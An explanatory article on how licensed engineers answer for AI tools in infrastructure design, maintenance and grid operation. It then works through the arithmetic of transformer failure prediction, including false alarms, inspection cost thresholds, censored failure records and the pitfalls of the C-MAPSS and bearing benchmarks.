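# Engineers' oversight of AI in infrastructure maintenance, power grids and design

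## What engineers answer for and where AI works in infrastructure

Engineers who oversee AI in infrastructure check, limit and answer for the machine-learning tools that now help design, maintain and run critical infrastructure, which includes power, water, transport, pipelines and other systems whose failure endangers or disrupts the public. Companies have used statistics and automatic control in these systems for decades. In machine learning, an algorithm fits the software's rule to data, rather than a person writing it. Such tools are spreading into work for which a named person, often a professional engineer, remains answerable.

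### Licence, seal and responsible charge

A professional engineer holds a licence, registration or charter from a recognised body and must follow its code of conduct. In the United States, state boards issue licences, and NCEES, the council of those boards, publishes a template for the state statutes. This template, the *Model Law* (2023), requires professional engineers to qualify through education, training, experience and examination. It reserves for licence holders any service that requires engineering training and could affect public health, safety and welfare, including designing systems and commissioning them once finished. The template has no force until a state adopts it, and the details vary from state to state.

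An engineer's seal is a stamp or electronic mark that goes on finished documents along with a signature. According to the Florida Board of Professional Engineers (FBPE), an engineer who signs, dates and seals a document vouches that it is authentic and accepts responsibility for its accuracy. In New York, according to the New York State Education Department's *Professional Seals and Signatures*, the seal also means that, to the best of the engineer's knowledge, the work is accurate, meets the applicable codes and follows customary practice. Because this assurance is limited to what the engineer knows, it does not guarantee that nothing will fail.

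Engineers may seal only work over which they had responsible charge. NCEES defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision of the work, and North Carolina's board, in NCBELS's *Responsible Charge Rule Amendment Article* (2024), also requires full professional knowledge of it. Under the Florida Administrative Code's *Definitions* (2009 version), engineers must make the decisions that affect public safety, or review and approve them before anyone carries them out. They must judge whether a recommendation is valid and applicable before it enters the work, and must weigh the qualifications of whoever made it. They should also be able to answer questions about design criteria, methods of analysis and choice of materials in enough detail to leave little doubt that they made the decisions and knew enough to make them.

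Florida's list of such decisions includes developing and controlling operating and maintenance procedures, so the duty extends beyond drawings to the maintenance departments and control rooms where much of the AI in infrastructure is used. The operator who runs the system in real time need not be a licensed engineer, but an engineer may well have developed the procedures the operator follows.

Professional bodies differ on whether carefully reviewing someone else's finished work is enough. The US National Society of Professional Engineers holds that the engineer must take part from conception to completion, and that reading documents afterwards does not count as responsible charge. New York lets an engineer seal certain work that others prepared, such as mail-order house plans or prefabricated structures. The engineer must first write a thorough evaluation of the drawings, the calculations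 and the applicable codes, and must keep it for six years. The engineer may then bear responsibility as though he or she had prepared everything personally. New York's approach seems better suited to an AI tool bought from a vendor, but it only works if there are calculations to evaluate.

Responsible charge is separate from financial liability, which Florida's definition of the term and *Section 6703* of the California Business and Professions Code both expressly exclude. Negligence depends on the standard of care, which the Minnesota Supreme Court defined for engineers in *City of Eveleth v. Ruble* (1974) as the care, skill and diligence that members of the profession ordinarily exercise under like circumstances. As STRUCTURE magazine's *Couldn't Care Less* explains, the measure is the profession's ordinary skill, so an engineer's sincere best effort may fall short of it. An engineer can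 also be wrong without being negligent. Under New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions for cases against architects, a defendant who met the standard is not liable, whatever the result of the work.

Boykin (2019) warned design professionals in *Managing Great Expectations*, a legal briefing for NSPE, that the standard of care evolves as technology advances. If most engineers come to verify an AI tool's output in a particular way, an engineer who skips that check will be harder to defend in court. While a tool is new, there may be little ordinary practice to compare an engineer's work with.

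### Four jobs

AI does four jobs in infrastructure: design, analysis, maintenance and operation.

Design means deciding what to build and recording it in drawings and specifications. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) 101*, a guide for the Ontario Society of Professional Engineers (Longo, Shannon and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical case in which a trainee asks a chatbot to adapt a firm's standard specification to a project. A senior engineer compares the project-specific sections with the basis of design and approves them. It later emerges that the chatbot had also altered a standard passage that should never change, and the client faces a change order, a costly amendment to the contract. The senior engineer had checked the sections where a human trainee would most likely have made a mistake, but the chatbot's error was in the standard text.

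Analysis means working out how a structure or system will behave. Longo and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates the remaining fatigue life of steel bridge members, or how many more loading cycles they can take. It uses inspection records and readings from strain gauges, which measure how far the metal stretches. The estimate is probabilistic and may be poor for a bridge whose type, loads or climate fall outside the training data. The engineer then has to decide whether to restrict heavy traffic.

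In maintenance, AI is usually used for predictive maintenance, which means repairing or replacing equipment when data suggest it is likely to fail instead of on a fixed schedule. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, work through a fictional example. (Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment.) A company wants 30 days' warning of failures in an industrial generator, and hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only entry under "risk" is that the company might replace equipment too early. The entry doesn't mention a failure that comes without warning, which would often be worse for the people who depend on the generator.

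Operation means running the system from minute to minute. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, describes machine-learning software that gives operators real-time recommendations as demand and generation change, so that they can make faster and better-informed decisions.

The boundaries between these kinds of work are loose. A fatigue estimate is part of analysis when an engineer uses it to set a weight limit, and part of maintenance when the same engineer uses it to schedule a repair. The time available for checking differs more sharply from job to job. A specification can wait a week for a second reader, while an operator in the middle of a grid disturbance may have only minutes.

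### Kinds of tool

In this field, "AI" can mean several different kinds of software. A prediction model learns how past measurements relate to past outcomes and predicts a number or category for a new case, such as the probability that a generator will fail within a month. A surrogate model learns from the results of a slow physics calculation and approximates them much faster. A language model generates text from patterns in a very large body of writing, usually with some randomness, so the same request can produce different answers. A software agent, which may contain a language model, reads data, chooses an action and starts it, for instance by opening a work order.

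Prediction models are more typical close to the equipment than the language models and agents that public discussion of AI is mostly about. CISA places prediction models in local controllers, in the supervisory systems that operators watch, and in the analysis of stored plant data. It places language models mainly in business networks, where they may work on data exported from the plant. CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can produce plausible falsehoods. When a prediction model errs, it gives a wrong number that looks like all its other numbers.

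### Advisory and closed-loop use

An AI tool can be used in an advisory role, where a person decides whether to act on its output, or in a closed loop, where it acts by itself. The same software can be used either way, but the engineer's task differs a good deal between the two.

Longo and colleagues describe a plant where a tool predicts which equipment is most at risk and produces maintenance tickets. If a person approves each ticket, the engineer has to make sure that this person can make a real decision. The approver must understand how the tool reached its result, be trained in what the result means, and have a way to report mistakes. Longo and colleagues mention removing the approval step as a possible end goal. Tickets would then go straight to the repair crew without anyone checking whether a particular pump needs work that day, so the engineer would have to set limits in advance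 for every pump. The engineer would decide which machines the tool may take out of service and how many at once, which sensor faults should switch the tool off, who gets the alert, and how that person can stop the tool. A badly chosen limit would keep producing errors until somebody noticed.

The stakes are higher when an AI system controls equipment than when it issues a maintenance ticket. In another of Longo and colleagues' hypothetical cases, an AI system controls temperature, pressure and feed rates in a chemical plant, encounters a rare combination of conditions outside its training data, and makes an unsafe adjustment. They ask the engineers who build such a system to provide monitoring, alerts and a manual override, and those who install it to train staff and define when to intervene. CISA recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop and having a failsafe that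 returns the process to conventional automation or manual control.

Conventional automation is also closed-loop, and industrial controllers have long acted without human approval. Many run ladder logic, a programming language that resembles a wiring diagram. An engineer can read a ladder logic program rung by rung and work out what it will do for a given set of inputs, but a learned controller has no comparable text to read.

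Longo and colleagues observe that when a town uses AI to sort building permits, keeping a person in the decision preserves a clear line of accountability but limits how much work the town can automate. The person's approval also has to be genuine, and the researchers worry that reviewers will grow complacent if the system is nearly always right.

### Answering for a result one did not derive

In *Regulation in the AI Era*, Raybon (2025), the executive director of Florida's engineering board, raises the central question of whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" what an algorithm has produced. She answers that under Florida law only the licensed engineer in responsible charge can take responsibility. This leaves open how the engineer is supposed to do so, given that Florida's own test calls for detailed answers about methods of analysis. An engineer who relies on a learned model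 can describe the type of model and the data behind it, yet still be unable to reconstruct why a particular transformer received a high risk score. CISA lists this lack of explainability as a risk of AI because it makes errors harder to diagnose and correct and the system harder to audit.

Engineers' responsibility for a computer's output is not new. The Florida Administrative Code's *Use of Computer Software and Hardware* (1993), still in force in December 2024, makes engineers responsible for the results of any software they use in providing engineering services. But engineering software in 1993 mostly solved equations that an engineer could look up.

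Two parallel power lines carry 400 megawatts between them. In the standard simplified calculation, the power divides according to each line's reactance, *x*, which measures how strongly the line opposes alternating current. The first line's share is

P₁ = P × x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)

With reactances of 0.1 and 0.3, the first line carries 300 megawatts and the second 100. If a program prints 100 and 300, an engineer can find the mistake by hand and can probably guess that someone entered the lines in the wrong order. A surrogate model trained on thousands of solved cases might give 298 and 102, which is close enough for many purposes. But it uses a great many fitted coefficients, and an engineer cannot trace the division of power through them as through the formula. If the utility rebuilds the second line and its reactance drops to 0.1, the formula gives 200 megawatts on each line. An engineer can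 rely on the surrogate to come near that only if its training covered such networks, and the output doesn't show whether it did.

Engineers' oversight of software was imperfect before AI too. Vendors often kept the code of commercial programs secret, large structural models were far too complex to check by hand, and some engineers trusted software they should not have. The Online Ethics Center preserves a case from the CD-ROM era about an engineer who relied on a "how to" disc for facilities design. The reviewers objected that by ordering and using it he was in effect certifying his own competence. Still, engineers had ways to check a program's results, such as consulting a published equation, solving a simpler case by hand, or confirming that the forces balanced.

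How much of that option remains depends on the tool. With a surrogate model, an engineer can still run the slow physics calculation on selected cases and compare the results. For the specification that the chatbot edited, an ordinary comparison of the two texts would have shown every change. Predictions of equipment failure are the hardest to check, because there is often no equation to check them against and the engineer can only compare past predictions with what happened.

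Engineers have always used some results that they did not derive. Florida lets them adopt standard details from government manuals and accepted catalogues after whatever analysis their professional judgement calls for, and they can consider a colleague's qualifications when that colleague makes a recommendation. A model has no qualifications, and the nearest equivalent is its record on similar equipment and in similar conditions. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) advises engineers to approve only work that they understand sufficiently and can justify from principles, evidence and standards, which seems to leave room for such a record. Longo and colleagues ask for much the same in their bridge example. Before relying on the model's fatigue estimate, the engineer should find out what the training data covered, compare the model's output with known inspection results, check the safety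 factors, and state the answer as a range with a confidence level.

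## How predictive maintenance turns sensor readings into repair decisions

Judging a failure-prediction model by its past record requires some arithmetic and some knowledge of how sensor readings lead to repairs. Transformers, which raise or lower voltage, are a good example because utilities own many of them and few fail in any one year.

### Four ways to time a repair

Under run-to-failure maintenance, a company repairs or replaces equipment only after it breaks. This makes sense for a part that is cheap, quick to swap and harmless when it fails, but utilities also do it with equipment whose failure costs more. According to *Stochastic framework for scheduling preemptive upgrades of distribution transformers* (2025), they typically replace distribution transformers, the small units that serve streets and buildings, only after a failure. The paper also says this practice is likely to fall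 behind as electric cars and heat pumps add load.

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a large Californian utility, found in an internal review that it was running minor substation equipment to failure, according to the *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026) by Filsinger Energy Partners, which monitors PG&E's safety for the state regulator. In 2023 and 2024 PG&E spent about $357 million on emergency replacements in substations, twice the adopted level of $175.5 million. It underspent by about 35% on planned replacement of switchgear, circuit breakers and batteries. These totals don't prove that the underspending caused the emergencies, but a company that puts off planned replacement should expect more of them.

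Scheduled maintenance, also called preventive maintenance, services equipment at fixed intervals regardless of its condition. In *Data-Driven Fault Diagnosis and Reliability Analysis*, an overview for petroleum engineers, Hussain points out that wear depends on load, temperature, corrosion and history. A fixed interval is therefore too short for some machines and too long for others.

In condition-based maintenance, a utility acts when a measurement crosses a limit. For example, it sends a crew when the hydrogen in a transformer's oil passes a set level. Predictive maintenance combines several measurements to estimate whether or when the equipment will fail. The two approaches differ in degree, since a hydrogen limit is already a crude way to predict failure.

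A sensible utility will use all four maintenance policies at once, because predicting the failure of a cheap part that does no harm when it breaks won't save enough to pay for the sensor. *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (2025) states that costs fall and availability rises as a company moves from run-to-failure through to prediction, but that can't be true of every part.

### From measurements to features

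A large power transformer has paper-wrapped windings in a tank of oil. When the oil overheats or an electric arc passes through it, some of it breaks down into gases that dissolve in the rest. Ethylene suggests hot oil, acetylene suggests arcing, and carbon monoxide suggests overheated paper. Dissolved gas analysis measures these gases in a laboratory sample or with a monitor on the tank. *Power Transformer Health Index and Life Span Assessment* (2025), a review of the field, lists dissolved gas analysis among the usual inputs to health models, alongside temperature and operating history.

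In a hypothetical case, a transformer's ethylene has risen from 20 to 60 parts per million in three months. Its load has hardly changed, but its oil runs six degrees hotter than it did a year ago in similar weather.

Small transformers on poles seldom have gas monitors, so PG&E uses its customers' smart meters to watch them. A short circuit between turns of a winding changes the transformer's voltage ratio, which changes the voltage that the meters downstream record. Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2025) describes PG&E's failure-prediction model, IONA, which learns from meter voltage, load, weather, and records of past outages and failures.

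Someone has to clean the data before it reaches a model, because sensors drop out, clocks disagree, and company records may assign a house to the wrong transformer. PG&E runs a second, physics-based program that estimates the voltage drop across each transformer and uses anomalies in those estimates to find wrong ratings and wrong customer connections. *POWERED III* (Strelzoff, Cvijic and colleagues, 2026), a study of 25 substations, filled gaps by carrying the last reading forward, then the next one back, and used the column's median for any that remained. Most models need a rule like this, but a filled gap looks like normal operation even if the sensor dropped out because of a fault.

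The failure records also need cleaning, because the model learns from them what counts as a failure. Many are only free text that technicians typed into work orders. EPRI, the US utilities' research institute, is testing language software that extracts usable information from such notes. Its *Research Status & Deliverables* lists circuit-breaker records from 22 utilities but transformer records from only four. Strelzoff and colleagues had no maintenance logs, so they inferred that the interruptions in their data were unplanned, based partly on the lack of a weekly or seasonal pattern in the dates.

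Features are the numbers an analyst computes from cleaned data as inputs to the model. For the invented transformer, they might be the three-month rise in ethylene, the hours spent above rated load, and the difference between the measured oil temperature and the temperature expected at that load. Strelzoff and colleagues started with about 600 hourly channels per substation and kept 14. They then computed features such as the average voltage range over the previous 3, 7, 14 and 21 days. Comparing a short window with a long one shows whether the voltage has recently become less steady.

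### Models and their three outputs

Strelzoff and colleagues used gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors of the earlier ones. They labelled each past day by whether a service interruption followed within 21 days, then trained the trees to predict that label from the features.

*Stochastic framework for scheduling preemptive upgrades of distribution transformers* relies more on physics. It calculates a transformer's internal temperature from load and weather, then the heat damage to its insulation, and then its probability of failure, based on the observed lives of transformers. An engineer can check the first two steps against published equations, and only the last step depends on failure records.

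Maintenance models produce three main kinds of output. One is an anomaly score, which measures how unusual the readings are. Hussain notes that this suits equipment with few recorded failures, because the model can learn normal behaviour and flag departures from it. But unusual readings don't always mean a fault. If a bakery installs new ovens, the load on its transformer will change, and the score may jump although the transformer is fine.

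The second output is a probability of failure within a stated period. It is closely related to the hazard rate, which is the rate at which units that have survived to a given age fail at that age. From yearly records, an engineer can estimate it as

h = failures during the year / units in service at the start of the year

T&D World's *Predicting Distribution Transformer Failures* (2018) reported that about 2,000 distribution transformers fail each year at Commonwealth Edison, the utility that serves Chicago. That was less than 0.5% of its fleet, an average hazard rate below 0.005 per year. Utilities would like a separate rate for each age, make and model, but one company rarely sees enough failures of each kind to estimate one. EPRI's *P34.002 Substations Asset Data Analytics* describes pooling circuit-breaker data from the institute's members, partly to work out historical replacement rates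 by type and model.

If the hazard rate stays constant over a period of length T, the probability of failure in that period is

p = 1 − e^(−hT)

If h is 0.005 per year, p is about 0.5% over a year and 0.04% over 30 days, so a failure probability can't be interpreted without its period. Some models give only a relative likelihood. PG&E's *Distribution Event Probability Models v4 Documentation* describes models that estimate the relative likelihood of failures and ignitions over a wildfire season. Relative likelihoods are enough to rank equipment, but not to work out whether a particular inspection is worth its cost.

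The third output is remaining useful life, the estimated time until the equipment can no longer do its job. A transformer's hazard rate climbs as its paper insulation decays, so its expected remaining life is shorter than the average of 1/h that a constant rate would give, which is 200 years at 0.005 per year. The estimate depends on how fast the rate will climb at ages that few units in the fleet have reached. A single figure such as "eleven years" is convenient for a budget, but an engineer should also ask for the range around it.

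### Counting right and wrong alarms

To turn a probability into a yes or no, the utility picks a threshold and raises an alarm for every transformer above it. Three ratios describe how well the alarms match what happens afterwards:

Recall = failures that had an alarm / all failures

False-alarm rate = healthy units that had an alarm / all healthy units

Precision = failures that had an alarm / all alarms

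Suppose a utility has 10,000 transformers and 50 of them will fail this year, a rate close to the one in Chicago. Its model has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| | Fails this year | Does not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 498 | 538 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,452 | 9,462 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The model catches 40 failures and misses 10. It also raises about 498 false alarms, which is 5% of the 9,950 healthy transformers. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, is 40/538, or about 7%, so crews will find roughly 13 alarms in 14 to be false. The 5% false-alarm rate is a share of healthy transformers, not of alarms. Precision is low even though the model catches 80% of failures and flags only 5% of healthy transformers, because healthy transformers outnumber failing ones by 199 to 1.

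The same arithmetic makes overall accuracy a poor guide. This model classifies 94.9% of the transformers correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.5% correctly while missing every failure.

Software can achieve high precision much more easily when its target is common. PG&E's image-recognition software, Waldo, searches aerial photographs for types of wire connector that have started fires. Filsinger Energy Partners reports that Waldo's precision in PG&E's tests was between 79% and 94% for the three riskiest types. Waldo has since examined about 300,000 poles and flagged about 160,000 locations. Even mediocre software would be right fairly often with a target that common, so Waldo's precision can't fairly be compared with that of a model that predicts rare failures.

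### When an inspection is worth its cost

A model with 7% precision can still be worth keeping, depending on what an inspection and a failure cost.

Suppose an inspection costs C, a failure costs F, and the transformer's probability of failure is p. Leaving it alone costs p × F on average. If an inspection always prevents the failure, inspecting costs C and nothing more. The inspection is worthwhile when C is less than p × F, that is, when

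p > C / F

If an inspection costs $5,000 and a failure costs $500,000, the threshold for inspecting is a 1% chance of failure. If a model gives the transformer with the rising ethylene a 3% chance of failing this year, the expected loss is $15,000 and the utility should send a crew, even though the transformer would probably last the year anyway.

In the invented fleet, the 538 inspections cost $2.69 million and prevent 40 failures that would have cost $20 million, a net gain of about $17.3 million. The 10 missed failures still cost $5 million. Inspecting all 10,000 transformers would cost $50 million to prevent $25 million of damage, because the average transformer's 0.5% risk is below the threshold. The model saves money by separating a small group with a 7% risk from the rest, whose risk is about 0.1%.

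This result depends heavily on inspection preventing failure. If it does so only half the time, the threshold doubles to 2%. The invented programme would still break even if crews prevented about 13% of the failures they were warned of. It is more sensitive to the cost of a failure. A small transformer on a quiet street won't usually cost $500,000 when it fails, and at $50,000 the programme loses about $0.7 million a year. F should also count only the extra cost of an unplanned failure, since a worn-out transformer needs replacing either way.

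The result also depends on how often the utility runs the model, which is once a year in the example. About four transformers fail in a typical month. If the utility ran the model every month to predict failures in the next 30 days, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, crews would answer about 500 alarms to catch three of those failures, spending $2.5 million to prevent about $1.6 million of damage.

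The rule also needs an accurate probability for each transformer. The 7% is an average over all the alarms, and some of those 538 transformers may well be below 1%. If a utility has only enough crews for 200 inspections, it needs only a ranking, because it can inspect the 200 transformers with the highest scores.

F does not cover every consequence of a failure. PG&E's substation engineers use a matrix with five levels of probability and five of consequence, according to slides that Doble Engineering (2026) published. The slides list reliability, employee safety, public safety and the environment as separate kinds of risk. Under rules like Florida's, an engineer must decide how much public danger justifies a repair that would not be worthwhile on financial grounds alone.

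### From alarm to work order

At PG&E, an alarm goes first to an engineer, who looks at graphs of the transformer's voltage and load. The company has added the transformer's rating and recent storms and heat to these graphs. It has also added software that sorts common cases into winding failures, loose neutral connections and wiring faults. If the engineer agrees that something is wrong, a crew goes out. PG&E says that in one case from 2026, the crew found a transformer with melted insulation and replaced it. The company estimates that the fault could have started a 17-acre wildfire.

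The crew's finding becomes a maintenance tag with a deadline. PG&E's two most urgent classes require repair within one day and within seven, and less urgent work goes into a queue. Filsinger Energy Partners describe two fires in 2025 that involved equipment already waiting in that queue. In one case, PG&E had tagged a fuse only 12 days before it failed. In the other, it had tagged a badly installed clamp in 2021, and three annual reassessments had found no change in the clamp's condition. These cases may not have involved a model, but they show that an inspection can find a fault and still not prevent a failure if the repair comes too late.

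Utilities can save money by grouping repairs. PG&E reports that combining tags on the same circuit in 2024 cut the cost of replacing poles and overhead equipment by nearly 20%. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026) proposes language-model agents that link alerts to past work orders and suggest which jobs to do in one visit. The agents were tested on building chillers, which are simpler to take out of service than a substation. The paper also used a statistical model to predict the next work order from the current one, but in up to 14.7% of cases the list of predictions did not include the job that actually came next.

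### Results from the field

Published results are easy to misread because a model can find a real problem without correctly predicting a failure. In 2021 PG&E was testing an early model meant to predict failures within 30 days among 900,000 transformers. *Like a 'Car Check-Engine Light'*, Vanrenen's article for the company's own news site, reported that engineers had completed over 200 reviews and confirmed an anomaly in nearly 70% of them. That is a good rate for finding problems, but it is little evidence of how many of those transformers would have failed within 30 days, which is what precision would measure.

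Strelzoff and colleagues trained their model on data from January 2024 to January 2025, then tested it retrospectively on the following two months. The model predicts protective shutdowns rather than transformer failures. In a protective shutdown, equipment disconnects itself because of disturbances on the grid. With an alarm threshold of 70%, the model predicted about 80% of interruptions, typically around eight days ahead. At four substations that the paper presents as representative, it predicted eight of ten interruptions with no false alarms.

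The false-positive rate across all 25 substations was near 20%, although the abstract describes "minimal false positives". If that means a fifth of ordinary days were wrongly flagged, each substation would have had about 12 days of false alarms in two months. The paper gives the days before an interruption as 0.6% of the data, in which case only about 2% of flagged days would be correct. But that 0.6% seems to count only the 78 interruptions themselves. Counting all 21 days before each one could raise the share to about 12%, and the proportion of flagged days that are correct to about 35%.

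Even 35% doesn't fit the paper's claim that its probabilities are calibrated. If they were, about 70% of the days given a 70% risk would precede an interruption. The 70% threshold is also odd because, under the cost rule, waiting for that much risk makes sense only if an interruption costs about 1.4 times as much as responding to the warning.

The largest recent deployment with published numbers is PG&E's SmartDetect, which combines IONA with the physics-based program and uses data from about 5.7 million meters. Filsinger Energy Partners report that PG&E counted 662 cases in 2025 in which SmartDetect was useful, 41 of them thefts of electricity. PG&E also judged that SmartDetect had prevented 13 fires and that three other kinds of line sensor had prevented four more. It simulated how each of these 17 fires might have spread from its location in that day's weather, and estimated the avoided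 losses at between $9.3 million and $17.7 million. PG&E also believes the four technologies together avoided 12 million minutes of customer outages, which it valued at about $37.6 million.

These are PG&E's own estimates of events that didn't happen. To calculate precision and recall, an engineer at another utility would need not only the count of useful finds but also the number of false alarms and the number of transformers that failed without an alarm. Ignitions from PG&E's equipment fell from 1,011 in 2024 to 879 in 2025, but even if PG&E is right about all 13 fires, SmartDetect would account for only about a tenth of the drop. PG&E said in 2025 that it would take several wildfire seasons to detect a statistically meaningful reduction in ignitions from its new monitoring devices, and in 2026 it still considered it too early to calculate benefit-to-cost ratios.

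## How predictive maintenance fails

A utility still waiting for results, as PG&E is, can look for known problems. Many begin in the records a model learns from. Others begin with a bad sensor or a change on the grid, and some begin after the model has correctly predicted a fault, when the warning comes too late or nobody follows it up.

### Too few recorded failures

Because utilities buy and maintain equipment so that it seldom fails, a model has few failures to learn from. Causing failures on purpose is expensive or slow. Le and Nguyen (2026) note in *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* that accelerated life tests on jet engines cost millions of dollars, and that wearing out a battery by charging and discharging it takes months or years.

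Le and Nguyen calculate how many complete records, each following one machine until it fails, are enough to train a model. Leaving out smaller terms, the number grows as

n ∝ p / ε²

where p measures the model's flexibility (roughly, how many different patterns it can fit) and ε is the tolerated gap between its error on the training records and its error on new machines. Halving that gap takes four times as many records. Known physics can replace some of the data. For one common type of neural network, they calculate that building in the right equation for wear would cut the records needed by 93%, although the wrong equation can make predictions worse. Their formulas agree with published results only to within a factor of two or three on average, so they are better for comparing two plans than for deciding how many transformers to monitor.

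A good score based on only a few failures is weak evidence. If a model catches eight of ten failures, its measured recall is 80%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. Strelzoff and colleagues' result at their four representative substations was of this size. A record with no failures is also weak evidence. If 200 transformers of one make run for a year without a failure, their true hazard rate could still be as high as 1.5%, about three times the average in Chicago.

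The usual remedies are to use a simpler model, build more physics into it, report an anomaly score instead of a probability, and pool records between companies, provided they define "failure" the same way.

### Repairs that hide failures

Maintenance removes failures from the records. When a crew replaces a worn transformer, nobody finds out when it would have failed. Statisticians call such a record censored because it gives only a minimum for the transformer's life. *SurvCF(t)* (2026), a paper on explaining failure predictions, describes this as the dominant kind of censoring in predictive maintenance, since many reliable machines outlast the observation period.

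Suppose a utility has 1,000 transformers and replaces nearly all the heavily worn ones at the start of January.

| | Lightly worn | Heavily worn |
|---|---|---|
| In service on 1 January | 800 | 200 |
| Chance of failing within the year if left alone | 1% | 20% |
| Replaced in the first days of January | 0 | 195 |
| Failures during the year | 8 | 1 |
| Failures as a share of units on 1 January | 1% | 0.5% |

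An analyst who labels every transformer "failed" or "did not fail" will label the 195 replaced units "did not fail". A model trained on those labels will estimate a 0.5% risk of failure for heavily worn transformers, half the risk for lightly worn ones. If the utility trusted the model and stopped replacing heavily worn transformers, about 40 of 200 would fail in a year instead of one.

The analyst should count only the units that were still exposed to failure. One of the five remaining worn transformers failed, which gives a failure rate of 20%. That happens to be correct, but with only five units the 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 72%.

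When crews replace units throughout the year, analysts can use the Kaplan–Meier method. At each date on which something fails, the analyst divides the number of failures, d, by the number of units in service just before, n. The estimated chance of surviving the whole period is

S = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

A replaced unit counts towards n, the number of units in service, until it is removed. If one of ten units fails, crews then replace four healthy ones, and one of the remaining five fails, the estimated survival rate is 9/10 × 4/5, or 72%. Counting the replaced units as survivors would overestimate survival at 80%, and discarding their records would underestimate it at 67%.

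Ganesaraman and Kulkarni (2026), in *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling*, apply Kaplan–Meier estimates to companies that replace every part at a fixed interval, as an airline might replace all the turbine blades at an engine overhaul. If overhauls come every three years, every blade recorded as failing will be less than about three years old, even if most blades could last for ten. They prove that a company using these estimates will eventually settle on the cheapest interval. They also point out that a company learns more from long intervals than from short ones, because one that overhauls every three years can work out what overhauling every two years would have cost, but not the other way round.

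Their companies replace parts regardless of condition. This matters because if crews replace the worst-looking transformers first, the remaining ones are healthier, and a Kaplan–Meier estimate based on them will understate the failure risk of those removed. I don't expect any formula to correct this bias completely without more information about condition. The utility can get some by examining the units it removes and recording how close to failure they were, or by leaving a few worn units in service where a failure would do little harm.

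Partial records can also contain less signal than their length suggests. Le and Nguyen measure the signal in a record by squaring the wear rate and adding it up over time. If wear grows as the cube of age, the first half of a machine's life contains (1/2)⁵, or 1/32, of the signal, so an analyst would need about 32 records of that length to match one complete record.

If predicted risk stays flat or falls as wear increases, engineers have reason to suspect censoring. A model that prevents failures can also censor the data used to train its replacement. In the earlier example of 10,000 transformers, crews answer 538 alarms and prevent 40 failures. If an analyst then retrains the model on that year's outcomes, the readings that set off the alarms will look harmless. To avoid this, crews have to record why they replaced each unit and what they found.

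### A benchmark in which every engine fails

Because real failures are scarce, researchers often simulate them. In 2008 NASA researchers published C-MAPSS, a set of simulated sensor records from turbofan jet engines, which became a standard test for predicting remaining useful life. According to *Physically-Constrained Mamba-SDE for Remaining Useful Life Prediction under Irregular Observations* (2026), every engine starts out normal and degrades continuously until it fails. The dataset's four subsets each have one or two kinds of fault and one or six operating conditions.

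*Time-Series Retrieval for Grounding Multimodal Language Models in Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026) describes the task, in which a model trains on complete records that end in failure, then estimates how many operating cycles each engine had left from test records that stop before failure. *CruiseBench* (2026) notes that C-MAPSS keeps only one snapshot of the readings per cycle, so it omits most of what happens within a flight. A 2021 successor, N-CMAPSS, simulates climb, cruise and descent from recorded flight profiles.

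C-MAPSS was useful because it let researchers compare methods on the same engines without destroying any. But a good score on it is weak evidence of how a model will do in a fleet that people maintain. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) uses the benchmark to test a method for scheduling overhauls, but has to assume what an overhaul does because C-MAPSS contains no maintenance. No training engine leaves service before it fails, so the censoring problem never arises. Every test engine is already on its way to failure, so a model never has to pick out a few failing units from thousands of healthy ones, the task that produced most of the false alarms in the transformer example. The test engines also come from the same simulator as the training engines.

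The choice of score matters as well. Root-mean-square error treats a prediction that is 20 cycles too early like one that is 20 cycles too late. NASA's researchers also proposed a penalty that is harsher on late predictions, which leave an engine flying after it should have come in for repair. For an error of d cycles,

penalty = e^(d/10) − 1 if the prediction is late

penalty = e^(d/13) − 1 if the prediction is early

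If one model is always 20 cycles early and another always 18 cycles late, the second has a lower root-mean-square error but a higher penalty per engine (5.0 against 3.7). *Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS* (2026) warns that a method can improve squared error on the benchmark while doing worse on late predictions, and that reported gains depend on how researchers set up the comparison.

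It is unclear how far performance falls between C-MAPSS and the field. To measure the drop, researchers would need a real fleet with full maintenance records and an operator willing to disclose its missed failures. There is better evidence on the narrower problem of how much a badly designed test can inflate a score.

### The same machine in training and test data

Every bearing vibrates slightly differently because of how it was made and mounted. If recordings of one faulty bearing appear in both the training and the test data, a model can score well by recognising the bearing instead of the fault. This is a form of data leakage, in which the test data contain clues that the model wouldn't have in real use.

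In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) measured the effect using public laboratory data from several universities. They kept each trained neural network fixed and changed only the test recordings, so any difference in score had to come from those recordings. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen recording with a fault above one without, and guessing gives 50%. The ranges below cover three ways of presenting the vibration signal to the network.

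| Test recordings | Paderborn | Case Western Reserve | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later parts of the training recordings | 99–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Include training bearings under other loads, speeds or fault severities | 87–92% | 100% | 90–94% |
| Only bearings absent from training | 54–77% | 63–64% | 87–90% |

On Paderborn bearings not used in training, the best tuned network had a false-alarm rate of 24% for inner-ring faults and 60% for outer-ring faults when its threshold was set to catch 90% of each type. A 60% false-alarm rate is too high for the network to be of much use to a maintenance department.

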